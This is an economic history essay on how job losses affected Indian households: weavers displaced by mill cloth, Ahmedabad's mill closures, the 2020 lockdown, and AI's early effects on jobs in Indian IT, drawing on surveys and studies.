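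Self-employment among people with a high-school diploma rose by about 1 percentage point after a large tariff cut, and the rise was no larger where enforcement was weak. This doesn't show how many would become self-employed if formal employers everywhere stopped hiring them. The clerk in Pune could keep accounts for small shops from home, but only as long as the shopkeepers found him cheaper or more trustworthy than the software.

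## Case histories of Indian weavers and mill workers who lost their trades

The tariff studies measure how many people ended up in informal work, but not what their families went through. Historians and anthropologists have recorded more of that experience, and textile workers are among their best-documented Indian cases. In the nineteenth century, several million people lost their trades to machine-made yarn and cloth. In the 1980s and 1990s, most of the mills in Ahmedabad, in the western state of Gujarat, closed.

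### Why spinners lost more than weavers

Spinners turn raw cotton into yarn, and weavers turn yarn into cloth. Machines ended hand spinning almost completely, but they also made yarn cheaper for hand weavers.

Mill yarn was more even than hand-spun yarn and less likely to break, so weavers bought it eagerly. Hand spinners in northern India had some protection at first, because mill machinery could not easily handle the short fibres of the local cotton. Then the American Civil War cut off the mills' usual supply in the 1860s, and textile firms adapted their machines to Indian cotton. Railways carried the yarn inland. Much of it came from India's own factories, which by 1880 spun more than twice as much as the country imported.

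Power looms wove plain cloth, such as white cotton for dhotis, faster than handlooms, but they lost much of that advantage on patterned saris, which needed frequent changes of yarn. Nagar (2024), in *Essays in the Economic History of India*, finds that from 1900 Indians bought handloom and power-loom cloth in nearly fixed proportions, even though the relative prices of the two changed substantially. He estimates employment by dividing output by what one worker could produce in a year. The table gives his figures in millions.

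| Year | Hand spinners | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 4.35 | 2.65 |
| 1860 | 4.54 | 2.57 |
| 1880 | 2.89 | 1.68 |
| 1900 | about 0.8 | 2.84 |
| 1940 | 0.81 | 2.10 |

More than four-fifths of hand-spinning jobs disappeared between 1860 and 1900. Weaving lost about 900,000 jobs by 1880, regained them, then lost another 740,000 by 1940. By the second fall, weavers had adopted the flying shuttle, which carries the thread across the loom faster, and customers did not want enough extra handloom cloth to keep everyone busy. Imports can't explain that fall, because tariffs were rising. In one town in central India, officials handed out the new shuttles, the price of cloth fell, and the weavers resolved as a caste to burn the shuttles.

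### Why historians disagree about the numbers

In 1976, Amiya Bagchi was among the first to quantify the decline. He compared a British official's survey of part of the Gangetic plain in the early nineteenth century with the census of 1901. According to Scroll.in, the share of people in spinning, weaving and similar industries fell from 18.6 to 8.5 per cent.

Vicziany (1979), in *The Deindustrialization of India in the Nineteenth Century*, criticised Bagchi's method, and the debate has continued. Francis Buchanan, the official whose figures Bagchi used, seems to have overestimated the population, which would also inflate the number of spinners. But Nagar accepts that this region probably suffered badly. Buchanan counted 42,888 looms in south Bihar around 1810, and a government committee reported 21,598 in the same districts in 1942. In Madras, by contrast, the number of looms did not fall,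 and in Punjab handlooms used about twice as much yarn in 1940 as in 1861. Bagchi's findings may therefore be roughly right for Bihar but unrepresentative of India as a whole.

Roy (2011), in *Consumption of cotton cloth in India, 1795-1940*, estimates handloom output from the supply of cotton rather than from counts of people. He multiplies the area under cotton by an average yield and subtracts exports. He takes off a tenth for quilts and other uses and a quarter of the rest for waste in spinning, adds imported yarn, and converts the total into cloth. By this method, handloom output barely changed between 1820 and 1860 and fell by about a third by 1880.

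Roy had no figure for the area planted with cotton in 1820, however, so he worked back from 1840 by assuming it had hardly changed. The steady output before 1860 is therefore partly a product of his method. Nagar's employment figures have the same problem because they are based on Roy's output estimates. Roy has handloom output still falling in 1900, to 646 million square yards, but Nagar uses the following year's 1,144 million because plague in Bombay had disrupted the mills in 1900. Any conclusion about whether weaving recovered before the end of the century depends heavily on how 1900 is treated.

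Clingingsmith and Williamson (2005), in *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent*, trace the decline to the eighteenth century. They argue that the break-up of the Mughal empire and more frequent droughts made grain more expensive. Spinners and weavers lived close to subsistence, so their money wages had to rise with the price of food, and Indian cloth became less competitive before British factories had much effect. The mechanism is plausible, but they concede that the wage and price data are thin. Nagar objects that Bengal's handlooms used more yarn after about 1815, when this account implies they should have used less.

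Part of the dispute is over what "deindustrialisation" means. Clingingsmith and Williamson distinguish a "strong" form, in which the number of industrial workers falls, from a "weak" one, in which only their share does. On Nagar's figures, there were slightly more handloom weavers in 1900 than in 1820, but their share of the population fell from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent. Hand spinning declined in both senses. The later date is also more plausible for spinning, because mill yarn was expensive to move inland before the railways. Nagar has since published new employment estimates for 1800 to 1940 in *Indian deindustrialization revisited* (2026), so the numbers may change again.

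Jobs disappeared slowly by modern standards, even on Nagar's figures, which he thinks are more likely too high than too low. Hand spinning lost about 93,000 jobs a year over four decades. That was roughly 0.1 per cent of India's workforce each year, if 35 per cent of the population worked, as he assumes. But a district that had just got its railway would have lost jobs much faster.

### Where the spinners and weavers went

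Few records of the spinners survive. Most earned very little, and the mills could not have employed them all, since India's spinning factories had only about 133,000 workers in 1900. Nagar measures spinners' earnings in rice and finds that pay had to fall a long way before they stopped spinning. He infers that they had few alternatives. Some families did not allow women to earn money any other way, so their wives and widows kept spinning for almost nothing.

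Many weavers kept their trade by switching to cloth that power looms could not make. Weavers' average earnings, again measured in rice, show no decline between 1800 and 1940. But these averages cover only people who were still weaving, and the weavers who did worst are the most likely to have left. Less skilled weavers had never earned much more than farm labourers, and they moved between weaving and farm labour as prices changed.

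Others moved away. The Koshtis, a weaving community, left in large numbers for day labour in Berar, a cotton-growing region, according to a colonial report quoted in a school history textbook from NCERT, India's national curriculum council. *The invisible women of colonial India's textile industry*, published in The Wire, reports that former weavers also went to city mills, railways and printing presses and to plantations overseas, and that many women stayed behind.

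The textbook also describes an earlier period, when weavers fled the East India Company's purchasing agents and set up their looms in villages where they had relatives. Relatives could help a weaver escape an abusive local agent, but they could do much less about cheap mill cloth, which also lowered the price of the plain cloth they wove themselves.

Roy estimates that the average Indian's cloth consumption doubled between 1820 and 1900, from 5.1 to 10.9 square yards a year. Millions of customers gained a little, but nobody used any of that gain to support the spinners.

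### How Ahmedabad's mills closed

At their peak, Ahmedabad's 63 composite mills, which spun and wove under one roof, employed about 155,000 people. *Negotiating deindustrialization* (Barua, 2022) describes them as among the best-paid industrial workers in India, but by the late 1970s nearly half had no permanent job.

One cause of the mills' collapse was competition from small powerloom workshops, which used the same kind of machine with cheaper labour. After independence, the government restricted mills' investment in weaving to protect handloom weavers, but the workshops took much of the trade the policy was meant to save. From the late 1960s, investors in Ahmedabad put money into powerlooms and chemicals on industrial estates at the edge of the city. According to Barua's *In the Shadow of the Mill*, officials there often ignored breaches of the rules. The mills' spinning departments remained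 reasonably profitable while their weaving sheds lost money, and some owners offered to reopen their mills if they could scrap the looms.

The work continued in workshops, where some former mill hands did much the same job for less money and with no security. A displaced clerk might not have even that option, because software can do the work without a lower-paid clerk to run it.

Abhay Mills first stopped calling in substitute workers, then ended the third shift, then dismissed large numbers of staff, and finally closed in early 1984. The closure of Ahmedabad's last state-run mill was even more drawn out. Vibes of India's *Rajnagar Mill Closure Marks End Of NTC Era In Ahmedabad* reported that the mill stopped work in March 2020, paid its workers irregularly afterwards, and was about to shut for good. Workers in this position may not look for other work, in case the mill reopens.

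Chowdhury's *Industrial Restructuring Unions and the State* (1995) reports that about 50,000 workers lost their jobs in 1983–84, or one in every forty residents of Ahmedabad. If each supported a household of four, nearly a tenth of the city's residents lived in households that lost a mill wage within two years. Barua puts job losses over the whole collapse at more than 100,000. ASAP Connect's *The Worker and the Machine* reports that the number of mills fell from 85 in 1985 to 23 in 1994, a count that must include more than the composite mills.

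According to Chowdhury, most of the 50,000 did not receive the compensation or other benefits they were owed, though there seems to be no exact count. The central government offered voluntary retirement schemes to public employees but nothing comparable to workers in private mills. The main union, the Textile Labour Association, had grown out of a strike that Gandhi led in 1918 and preferred arbitration to confrontation. It alone had the right to negotiate with the owners, and it failed to get the workers either their money or other jobs.

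### Life after the mill

The Dutch sociologist Jan Breman spent years among the families of former mill workers. *Coping with impoverishment*, a chapter in his 2004 book with the photographer Parthiv Shah, describes some households as destitute and far more as struggling to make ends meet. The chapter gives neither a sample size nor an average fall in earnings, so it is better evidence of what families went through than of how common those hardships were.

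The men's new jobs were less skilled and much worse paid. Women often showed them how to find informal work, because the mills had pushed women out decades earlier. Since then, the women had been sewing, rolling incense sticks or selling vegetables. In home workshops, the man fetched materials from a contractor and collected the payment, while his wife and children made the goods. Such people count as self-employed, but Breman (2026), in a review of a book on informal workers, argues that they may depend on the trader much as an employee does on an employer.

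The newcomers also took business from women of the Waghari caste, who had long sold vegetables on the street. The men set up in the front rows, where most customers passed, and left little room for the women's stalls. A household survey might record a former mill worker's move into trade as a success and miss the lost sales of the woman whose stall was behind his.

Employment figures could even have improved after a mill closed. Suppose a mill hand supported his wife and a son at school. When the mill closes, he sells vegetables, she sews for a contractor and the boy leaves school to work. The household now has three workers instead of one but may well be poorer.

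Mill workers and their families received free medical care through the Employees' State Insurance Scheme, a benefit Breman values at 10 to 15 per cent of their salary. Workers who retired or became disabled kept this formal protection, but those whom the mills dismissed lost it. Many of the dismissed workers then turned to untrained practitioners, who charged more.

Families kept up some spending for as long as they could. Redundancy money arrived in instalments, if at all, and most of it went on daily expenses. Children still attended primary school, but parents cut back on later education and training, and many young people started work with less schooling than their fathers. Men stopped speaking or refused food, couples fought, and more people came to clinics with heart trouble and high blood pressure.

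Other studies report broadly similar outcomes. Chowdhury found former mill hands in unstable self-employment, in casual labour or out of work. *Duration Of Unemployment And Re-employment* examines the closure of the New Rajpur mill. Barua quotes workers from that mill who compared the loss to a death in the family.

Barua also heard a less bleak account when she interviewed residents of the mill districts between 2011 and 2013. One man said that nobody had starved, as people had found work at powerlooms, driven rickshaws or run telephone booths. When compensation arrived, housing was among the first things families spent it on, and some added a storey, a tiled floor or a toilet. Breman's families had mostly spent theirs on living expenses. Both accounts could be accurate, since payments varied greatly and some came late. Barua could also interview only people who had stayed, so her account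 leaves out anyone who lost their home or moved to a better suburb.

None of these studies compares mill families with similar families who kept their jobs. They are still strong evidence that the closures caused the first loss of wages, because the loss followed so directly. They are weaker evidence that the closures caused a son's poor job fifteen years later, when much else in the city had also changed.

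### Why relatives could do so little

Breman's chapter does not report how much relatives gave or for how long, but the mills' hiring patterns suggest why help would have been scarce. Dalits, from castes that others once treated as untouchable, worked mainly in the spinning departments, and Muslims in the weaving sheds. Upper-caste Hindus did the bundling and reeling. The workers lived close together in small tenements around the mills. When a department closed, a man's cousins and neighbours were likely to lose their pay too.

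Most of Ahmedabad's mill hands could not fall back on a village either. They came largely from the city and the surrounding district, and colonial reports claimed that those born in the city had no contact with villages. After the mills closed, they stayed in Ahmedabad.

Support from outside the family failed as well. The union had run dispensaries and helped members get credit, but this support collapsed with the mills. In earlier years, workers had given up a day's wages or worked through holidays to help flood victims, one of the broadest kinds of risk sharing, but they got no such help when they lost their own jobs. "Now when we are jobless, why is there no relief fund for us?" asked a former worker at Monogram Mills. Some residents took apart the empty mills for bricks and scrap iron, which could bring in about 60 rupees a day.

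Poverty may also have weakened the families' networks for the next generation. Breman's households stopped celebrating family events with large meals and new clothes. They could not afford reasonable dowries, so daughters had to accept husbands their parents would once have turned down. If families gain helpful relatives through marriage, a poorer match means less help later.

Families with other resources fare better. The Mooknayak, a news site, reports that after recent textile and steel factory closures in Rajasthan, migrant workers had to stop sending home ₹2,000 to ₹5,000 a month. By contrast, a local steelworker who lost a job paying ₹25,000 had social security, no debts and a farm. Handicraft businesses might have hired some of the migrants, but they paid little and feared the workers would leave as soon as the factories reopened.

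### Did the closures lead to the violence of 2002?

In 2002, mobs attacked Muslims in Gujarat, and violence was widespread in the old mill districts of Ahmedabad. The Self-Employed Women's Association, a union of informal workers, had 55,000 members there, and 38,000 of them were victims, according to ASAP Connect's *The Withering Public*, an account of Breman and Shah's book.

Breman believes that the closures helped create the conditions for violence between Hindus and Muslims. In his view, the mills had given the two groups a shared workplace, and the union had appealed to them as workers. After the closures they competed for scattered jobs, with no common institution to represent them, and fell back on ties of caste and religion. This made it easier for politicians to divide them. The political scientist Ashutosh Varshney similarly argues that the union kept the peace by bringing Hindus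 and Muslims into regular contact.

This account fits poorly with the dates of Ahmedabad's serious communal violence, which broke out in 1941, 1946 and 1969, while the mills were still running, and again in 1981, before the main wave of closures. Jeevanbhai, a former union representative, told Barua that in 1969 some of his fellow representatives had driven Muslim mill workers out of their neighbourhoods. He attributed the calm inside the mills to Hindus and Muslims working in separate departments. This is one man's memory after four decades, but he had built a political career on communal harmony and had no obvious reason to invent a story that discredits his own union.

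Party organisation is a rival explanation for the violence. In March 1983, a new union belonging to the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, led nearly 150 workers from two closed mills on a march towards a lake. The workers threatened to drown themselves in it, and the police arrested them. After entering the city council in 1987, the party opened offices in the mill districts, ran health camps, gave out school supplies and recruited young Dalit men. The closures probably made this work easier, because people were angry with the old union and its ally, the Congress Party. But Muslims had lost mill jobs too, so unemployment alone cannot explain the direction the violence took.

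Informal workers sometimes unite. The Self-Employed Women's Association began as an offshoot of the mill union and now has more than two million members. Breman himself describes domestic workers, builders and platform workers joining factory workers in protests around Delhi in April 2026.

The closures may well have made Ahmedabad's mill districts more vulnerable to a campaign of hatred, but evidence from one city cannot show whether the violence would have happened if the mills had stayed open. Comparing Gujarati towns that lost their mills with similar towns that never had any would test this better than more interviews in Ahmedabad.

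## India's 2020 lockdown as a test of an economy-wide loss

The Ahmedabad closures struck one industry in one city, but in March 2020 India's government shut most of the national economy at four hours' notice to slow the spread of Covid-19. From 25 March only businesses it considered essential, such as banks and food shops, could open. Trains and buses stopped, which stranded many migrants in cities where they no longer had work. The government began to ease the rules in late April and lifted the national lockdown by 1 June.

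The 2020 lockdown is India's closest recent example of a sudden correlated loss. City wages, village incomes and the money migrants sent between the two all fell within weeks, and the rules banned much of the informal work that people would normally turn to. If the clerk in Pune had lost his job during the lockdown, his brother might have lost his too, and the building sites that hire day labourers would have been shut. *Workers at Risk* (Bussolo, Kotia and Sharma 2021), a World Bank comparison of formal and informal workers, reports that output in April–June 2020 was 23.9 per cent lower than a year earlier.

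Migrants fared especially badly. About 93 per cent of those interviewed in three poor districts of West Bengal had lost their jobs, according to Deccan Herald's *93% West Bengal migrants lost jobs due to lockdown, survey shows*. Nobody knows exactly how many went home. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Reverse migration to rural areas of origin* gives an official count of more than 10 million and another estimate of 25 million.

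### A region that lived on remittances

The most detailed evidence from villages comes from the Sundarbans, a low-lying delta in West Bengal where cyclones and salt water have ruined much of the farmland. *Livelihood in a Climate-change Vulnerable Region* (Doan, Michuda and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of household finances that began there before the pandemic. The researchers chose the original sample of 305 households at random from ten villages, and about 65 per cent of the households had a migrant member. For a year from November 2018, the families kept weekly diaries of their income, spending, remittances and loans.

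*Economic Impacts of the COVID−19 Lockdown in a Remittance‐Dependent Region* (*American Journal of Agricultural Economics*, 2020) compares the month after the lockdown announcement with that earlier record. Weekly income from local sources fell by ₹1,022, or 88 per cent, which implies a drop from about ₹1,160 to about ₹140. Remittances fell by 63 per cent. Some families had to send money to relatives stranded in cities, according to Virginia Tech's *Poor and climate-vulnerable regions hard hit by nationwide lockdowns* (2021). Ninety-two per cent of households cut the size of their meals, and the variety of food they ate fell by 56 per cent.

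Borrowing became harder too. Households borrowed less cash, the effective interest rate on cash loans rose, and more people asked for goods on credit instead. In ordinary years, many of these families took small loans, perhaps before planting or a festival, and soon repaid them. That works when some neighbours have cash to spare, but in April 2020 nearly everyone was short at once, as the theory of correlated losses would predict.

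Because the study compares each household with its own past, permanent differences between households in land or education can't distort the result. But it had no unaffected comparison group. Early spring may be a lean time in any year, and Cyclone Bulbul struck the region in November 2019, after the diary year ended. Neither seems likely to account for a fall of 88 per cent. The lockdown estimates may also be based on fewer than the original 305 households, and they cover only one month in an unusually vulnerable place.

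The pattern was similar in Bangladesh and Nepal. Barker, Davis and colleagues, in *Migration and resilience during a global crisis*, linked earlier surveys of four populations there to phone interviews in the first months of the pandemic. Earnings fell everywhere, but the declines were 14 to 25 per cent greater among urban migrants and households that had depended on migration. A son working in the city protects a family from a bad harvest, but in 2020 his income stopped too. Households' remittances also fell far more than official statistics showed, which is another reason to distrust national totals as a guide to how families are doing.

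Families without migrants could not rely on farming alone. In villages in the eastern state of Jharkhand, more than three-quarters of households lost income during the lockdown, according to *Effect of COVID-19 Pandemic on Food Systems and Determinants of Resilience*. One farmer there could not sell his crop because the markets were closed, and he could not travel to look for work.

### Who lost income and who stopped spending

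For the country as a whole, most researchers rely on the Consumer Pyramids Household Survey, a privately run survey of roughly 174,000 households. Every four months, each household reports its income and spending for each month since the last visit. *Explaining the Income and Consumption Effects of COVID in India* (Gupta, Malani and Woda, 2021) used the survey to compare 2020 with 2019.

In April, the worst month, average income was down 75 per cent among small traders and daily workers and 35 to 40 per cent among salaried employees. Within the salaried group, office workers lost about 20 per cent of their income, while manual and service workers lost about 50 per cent. Yet spending fell by roughly 40 per cent in every major occupational group.

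Income fell by up to 20 per cent between India's first recorded Covid-19 case, in January, and the lockdown in late March, probably because people were staying at home. This is therefore a test of a pandemic and a lockdown together.

Families that might have helped others lost income as well. In a second paper, *Inequality in India Declined During COVID*, Gupta, Malani and Woda (2021) sorted people by their household's income before the pandemic. In rural areas, the richest quarter lost a larger percentage of their income than everyone else and stayed further below their old level afterwards. They still had more money than their poorer relatives, but less to give away than before. The income gap had begun to narrow in 2018, so the pandemic may not have caused all of the decline in inequality.

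The survey probably missed some of the worst hardship. Its interviewers had to switch to the telephone, and the response rate fell from about 84 per cent to 64 per cent in January–April 2020 and 40 per cent in May–August. Migrants who were walking home were unlikely to respond. Critics also say the survey includes too few poor households.

### Insurance or closed shops?

The equal fall in spending is what full risk sharing predicts. Gupta and colleagues think credit or some other form of insurance helped. They suggest that extra precautionary saving by better-off households may have made it easier for poorer ones to borrow.

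They also ran a version of Townsend's test. When a household's income fell by 10 per cent relative to others', its spending fell by 0.94 per cent before the pandemic and 0.90 per cent during it. On this measure, households were as well protected as before. But the test, like Townsend's own, leaves out any loss that all households shared. Errors in reported income also make households look better protected than they are, and a hurried phone survey probably contains many.

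Closed shops could produce the same pattern without any insurance. A bank manager on full pay couldn't buy a refrigerator or eat in a restaurant. Spending on clothing and appliances fell by more than 90 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for food. Gupta and colleagues used data mainly from earlier years to estimate how households divide their budgets at different incomes, then predicted what people with April's incomes would have bought. Lower income explained why food took up more of the budget but not why spending on clothing collapsed. They attributed that collapse to a rise in clothing's effective price, a term that would include the difficulty of finding an open shop.

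Bussolo and colleagues found that households headed by an informal worker lost a larger share of their income than those headed by a formal worker, but cut their spending less. Between February and April, income per person fell by 78 per cent in informal households and 59 per cent in formal ones, while spending fell by 45 per cent in informal households and 64 per cent in formal ones. The study counted permanent salaried employees as formal workers, and temporary salaried and daily workers as informal.

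The table converts these percentages into rupees per person per month, starting from the average amounts in December 2019. It is only a rough guide because it applies the typical household's percentage change to the group's average.

| | Formal household | Informal household |
|---|---|---|
| Income before | 10,195 | 4,958 |
| Spending before | 4,879 | 3,015 |
| Income in April 2020 | about 4,180 | about 1,090 |
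| Spending in April 2020 | about 1,760 | about 1,660 |

Formal households still saved more than half of what they earned in April, so many had evidently cut spending for reasons other than a lack of money. In households whose heads kept formal jobs throughout, spending fell even though income held steady.

Closed shops can't be the full explanation for informal households, because these households spent about ₹570 more per person than they earned. They had to cover the shortfall with savings, loans or gifts. Savings alone could have been enough, since the shortfall was less than a third of what these households normally had left over each month. That surplus looks implausibly large for poor families, so the survey may have missed some of their spending, and many households surely had no such surplus. Still, one month's accounts give little reason to think that relatives covered most of the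 shortfall. The higher cost of borrowing in the Sundarbans also suggests that rich households' savings did not flow readily to the poor there.

Bussolo and colleagues offer two other explanations. First, food prices rose faster than other prices in the official indices, so poorer households may have consumed less than their spending suggests. Gupta and colleagues, however, inferred from household budgets that food had not become relatively more expensive, and the question remains open. Second, formal workers may have expected their losses to last, because a permanent job is hard to replace. If so, they cut back early to stretch their savings, as displaced clerks might. The same fear could also explain some of the caution among people still on full pay.

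I think closed shops explain most of what the better-off did.

### Indonesia's crisis of 1998

Indonesia's currency collapsed in the Asian financial crisis and its economy shrank by about 13 per cent in 1998, but the shops stayed open. Frankenberg, Smith and Thomas (2003), in *Economic Shocks, Wealth, and Welfare*, used a survey that interviewed the same families before and during the crisis. Households kept up their spending on food and cut back on things like clothing, so a fall in clothing sales doesn't by itself show that people had nowhere to shop.

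Indonesians could also do things that the lockdown prevented. Some households merged to save on living costs, and people worked more even as real wages collapsed. Rural families drew on their wealth, particularly gold, which kept its value as the currency fell. The crisis ruined some families but brought opportunities to others, so some people could still help. After widespread job losses from AI, people would also be free to move in with relatives or take extra work, though perhaps at falling wages.

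### Back to the farm

Farming was the main exception to the general loss of work. Gupta and colleagues compared people's work in interviews four months apart. The share who had moved into farming between interviews was higher in April–June 2020 than a year earlier, by 7.5 percentage points among salaried workers and 8.8 points among small traders and daily workers. Moves into farming were still unusually common in July–September, when other work was coming back.

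A family plot can always take on another worker, but it may not produce much more. Suppose four people grow 100 sacks of rice, or 25 each. Two sons then come home from the city, and their weeding raises the harvest to 108 sacks. Each person's share falls to 18 sacks, but a labour survey would count all six as employed.

Returning migrants competed with villagers who worked for wages. Most returnees soon looked for local work and accepted lower pay, which pushed wages down, according to the Lowy Institute's *India's hidden Covid crisis*. This account fits national figures for October 2020, when farm wages were still 20 to 30 per cent below their 2019 level, while non-farm wages were only about 10 per cent below.

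A policy director at Oxfam India told Scroll.in that farming in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh depends on remittances from cities, and that their sudden drop left households short of cash. Scroll.in also described a ten-member household that was spending ₹7,000 a month and earning no more than ₹4,000 after its migrants had come home.

*Lockdown and Rural Distress* (Limaye, Chandurkar and Choudhury, 2020) compared households whose migrants had returned with those whose migrants had not. Civil society groups telephoned 5,162 rural households in 12 states in the last week of April, and the International Food Policy Research Institute published the results. Households with a returned migrant were more likely to have borrowed, changed what they ate, or sold productive assets such as livestock. About 40 per cent of them reported more work for women, compared with 24 per cent of households whose migrants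 were still away and 19 per cent of those with no migrants.

The groups deliberately chose which places to survey, so their percentages don't represent rural India as a whole. The comparison also doesn't prove that the returnees caused the hardship, since the migrants who came home first may have belonged to poorer families. But the returnees could plausibly have added to it, because they needed to eat, had usually stopped sending money and probably came back with little.

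Many households borrowed grain or cooked food from relatives and friends, even in a month when most people had lost income. Villagers could still share food when they had run out of cash. This kept people fed for a while, but they couldn't use the food to repay loans.

### What the state supplied

More than 80 per cent of the households in Limaye and colleagues' survey relied on the public ration system for grain. Most of them also needed the village market, because the system supplies only a few kinds of food. In the Sundarbans, government food aid made the losses slightly easier to bear. Government cash transfers rose sharply across India during the lockdown but remained small compared with household incomes.

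Public works under the rural employment guarantee were shut when villagers first needed them and could not resume until 20 April, nearly four weeks into the lockdown. Bussolo and colleagues cite research that found the programme later cushioned rural job losses. Its funding still rose with demand at the time.

City workers had no such guarantee. Choudhuri, Pramanik and Desai (2022), in *Urban Exclusion*, surveyed more than 3,000 households in and around Delhi by telephone and found widespread loss of livelihoods and food insecurity. Many migrants struggled to get public help even after they reached their villages, according to Pande, Troyer Moore and colleagues (2022).

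### How the jobs came back

Most people who lost work soon found work again. Only 59 per cent of those with jobs in December 2019 were still working in April 2020, but by August total employment had nearly recovered. By October, average income was about 10 per cent below its 2019 level and spending about 20 per cent.

Informal workers were the first to lose their jobs. About 57 per cent of them were out of work in April, compared with 28 per cent of formal employees, although much of that gap reflected the industries they worked in. They also recovered faster. By August, income per person was about 4 per cent below its February level in households headed by an informal worker and 13 per cent below in those headed by a formal one. A street vendor can start again on the day the street reopens, and a builder can hire labourers without a contract, whereas a company takes longer to create a permanent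 post.

Much of the new work was self-employment, which rose from 48 to 55 per cent of all jobs between December and August. Formal employment's share fell by nearly 30 per cent. Some of that shift may reflect who answered the survey, but Bussolo and colleagues found the same direction of change among people they followed individually. Between December and April, 21 per cent of formal employees became self-employed, compared with about 8 per cent in a normal four-month period. Brazil took most of two decades to make a comparable shift after its tariff cuts. However, some of India's newly self-employed may have had hardly any customers in April 2020.

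Poverty fell after the lockdown but was still above its earlier level in July 2021, after a second and deadlier wave of infections. Pande and colleagues found in 2021 that former migrants who had returned to the cities were recovering, while those still in their villages were struggling. The migrants with the best prospects may have left the villages first, which would exaggerate the difference. Even so, village life had kept people going without giving them a new livelihood, and they recovered when they returned to the kind of work they had lost.

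Displaced office workers might not be able to do that. The government had closed workplaces that still had willing customers, and it could order them reopened. If software took over a company's accounts, lifting a rule would not bring back the clerks' jobs. Formal jobs were slow to return in 2020 even though employers still needed people to do them.

In other ways the lockdown was a harsher test than AI is likely to be. A clerk laid off because of AI could still take a bus to his village, sell vegetables or work on a building site. But he would also have more to pay for than families did under lockdown. In April 2020 they spent almost nothing on clothes, and their spending on education fell by about 90 per cent. If an informal household had kept up its normal spending on its April income, its monthly shortfall would have been about ₹1,900 per person instead of ₹570. Even by the survey's generous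 estimate of what such families save, every month without work would have used up a month's savings.

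## What AI has done to jobs so far and whose incomes it exposes

The lockdown stopped most kinds of work within days, whereas AI mainly does tasks that people do at a computer. In India, its effects should therefore appear first in information technology (IT), the industry that writes software and runs back offices for companies around the world. IT employs about six million Indians, roughly 1 per cent of the workforce, according to *India's IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026, reprinted from The Economist).

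### Is Indian IT surviving?

The industry was still adding jobs in 2026. Its trade association, Nasscom, counted 5.67 million workers in the 2023–24 financial year and 5.8 million in 2024–25, and expected 5.95 million for 2025–26, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*. That is growth of a little over 2 per cent a year. Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) put revenue growth for 2025–26 at 6.1 per cent, so revenue per worker rose by nearly 4 per cent in dollar terms.

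Company figures are more recent. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest firm, had 598,056 employees at the end of September 2026 (Dhruvaraj, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, 2026). HCLTech reached a record 230,339 (Free Press Journal, *HCLTech Adds 6,450 Employees In September Quarter, Headcount Hits Record 2.3 Lakh*, 2026). Infosys had 332,542, up 4,480 from June but only 551 from a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%*, 2026).

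The five largest IT firms added 16,055 people in April–September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). This comparison overstates the improvement, because TCS's decision in 2025 to lay off nearly 20,000 people held down that year's total.

The rest of the industry may be doing worse. *India's IT-BPM Hiring Slowdown* (2026), an August forecast by the recruitment firm HAN Digital, projected that the whole industry would add fewer than 70,000 people in April–September, down from about 95,000 a year earlier. If that was right, growth outside the five largest firms fell from about 92,000 jobs to fewer than 54,000 while the big firms were recovering. The credit-rating agency Crisil also expects little growth in revenue or staff this financial year or next, according to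 Sangeetha G's *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (2026).

### Fewer openings for graduates

A workforce can be hard to join even when it is growing. TCS planned to hire about 25,000 graduates in 2026–27, down from 44,000, according to News Arena India. Wipro had hired only 1,000 from engineering colleges by October, though it hoped to reach the previous year's 7,500 by March. Nasscom's president has said campus recruitment is well below its former level.

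That is a serious decline, but entry-level jobs haven't vanished. TCS, Infosys and HCLTech hired at least 24,000 graduates in April–September. The five largest firms grew by only 16,055 employees in total, so without those graduates they would have shrunk by about 8,000 or more. This is partly normal, since IT firms have long recruited from colleges and lost experienced staff to other employers. But it doesn't fit the idea that AI has mainly removed entry-level jobs.

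Mid-career workers may be at greater risk. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that employers were not replacing everyone they laid off, particularly workers with five to 12 years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. She said AI was reducing the need for routine work in these roles. IT hiring as a whole had fallen by 3 per cent. Hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing by about 16 per cent a year, but the people losing their jobs often lack the skills for this work.

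Headcounts also don't measure pay. If a firm lets go of an engineer with ten years' experience and hires a new graduate instead, it employs as many people as before but pays less in wages, and the engineer's family may lose most of its income.

A company can also shrink without dismissing anyone. Infosys's IT services business lost 12.7 per cent of its staff to resignations in the year to September 2026. If people resigned at that rate across the whole company, about 42,000 would leave in a year, so a hiring freeze could quickly remove more jobs than TCS's layoffs did. Resignations would probably fall if other firms stopped hiring as well.

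### How much of this is AI?

AI is only one of several plausible causes. The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) attributes cuts in entry-level jobs to automation and to over-hiring after the pandemic. Foreign clients have also been spending cautiously for several years. Gaurav Vasu, head of the research firm UnearthInsight, argues that staff numbers at the five largest firms are still growing roughly in line with revenue, which would suggest that AI has not yet let them do much more work with the same number of people.

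The argument has a gap, however, because clients who know that AI has made the work cheaper may demand lower prices. Revenue and staff numbers would then slow together, and the ratio between them wouldn't show why. Profits are at least consistent with AI having some effect. TCS and Infosys kept their operating margins at 24 and 21 per cent in July–September 2026, and *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) attributes part of the industry's performance to AI-led productivity.

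Nasscom's chairman, Srikanth Velamakanni, says AI will speed up the growth of India's IT industry rather than threaten it. Outlook India's *Slow Death of IT Sector Jobs* (2026) takes the opposite view and reports that the American software company Oracle laid off 12,000 people in India in March 2026. The evidence to late 2026 suggests that the industry is surviving, but that careers in it have become harder to start and less secure.

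Official surveys can't yet show how much AI has contributed to changes in employment. *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used India's main labour survey to follow employment from 2018 to 2025. Employment grew, but much of the growth was in self-employed farming and low-skill work outside farming. This suggests that good jobs were scarce well before AI could do much office work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) notes that India has little rigorous research on which skills AI is replacing and which it is helping people to use, so much of the debate relies on claims by employers and software vendors.

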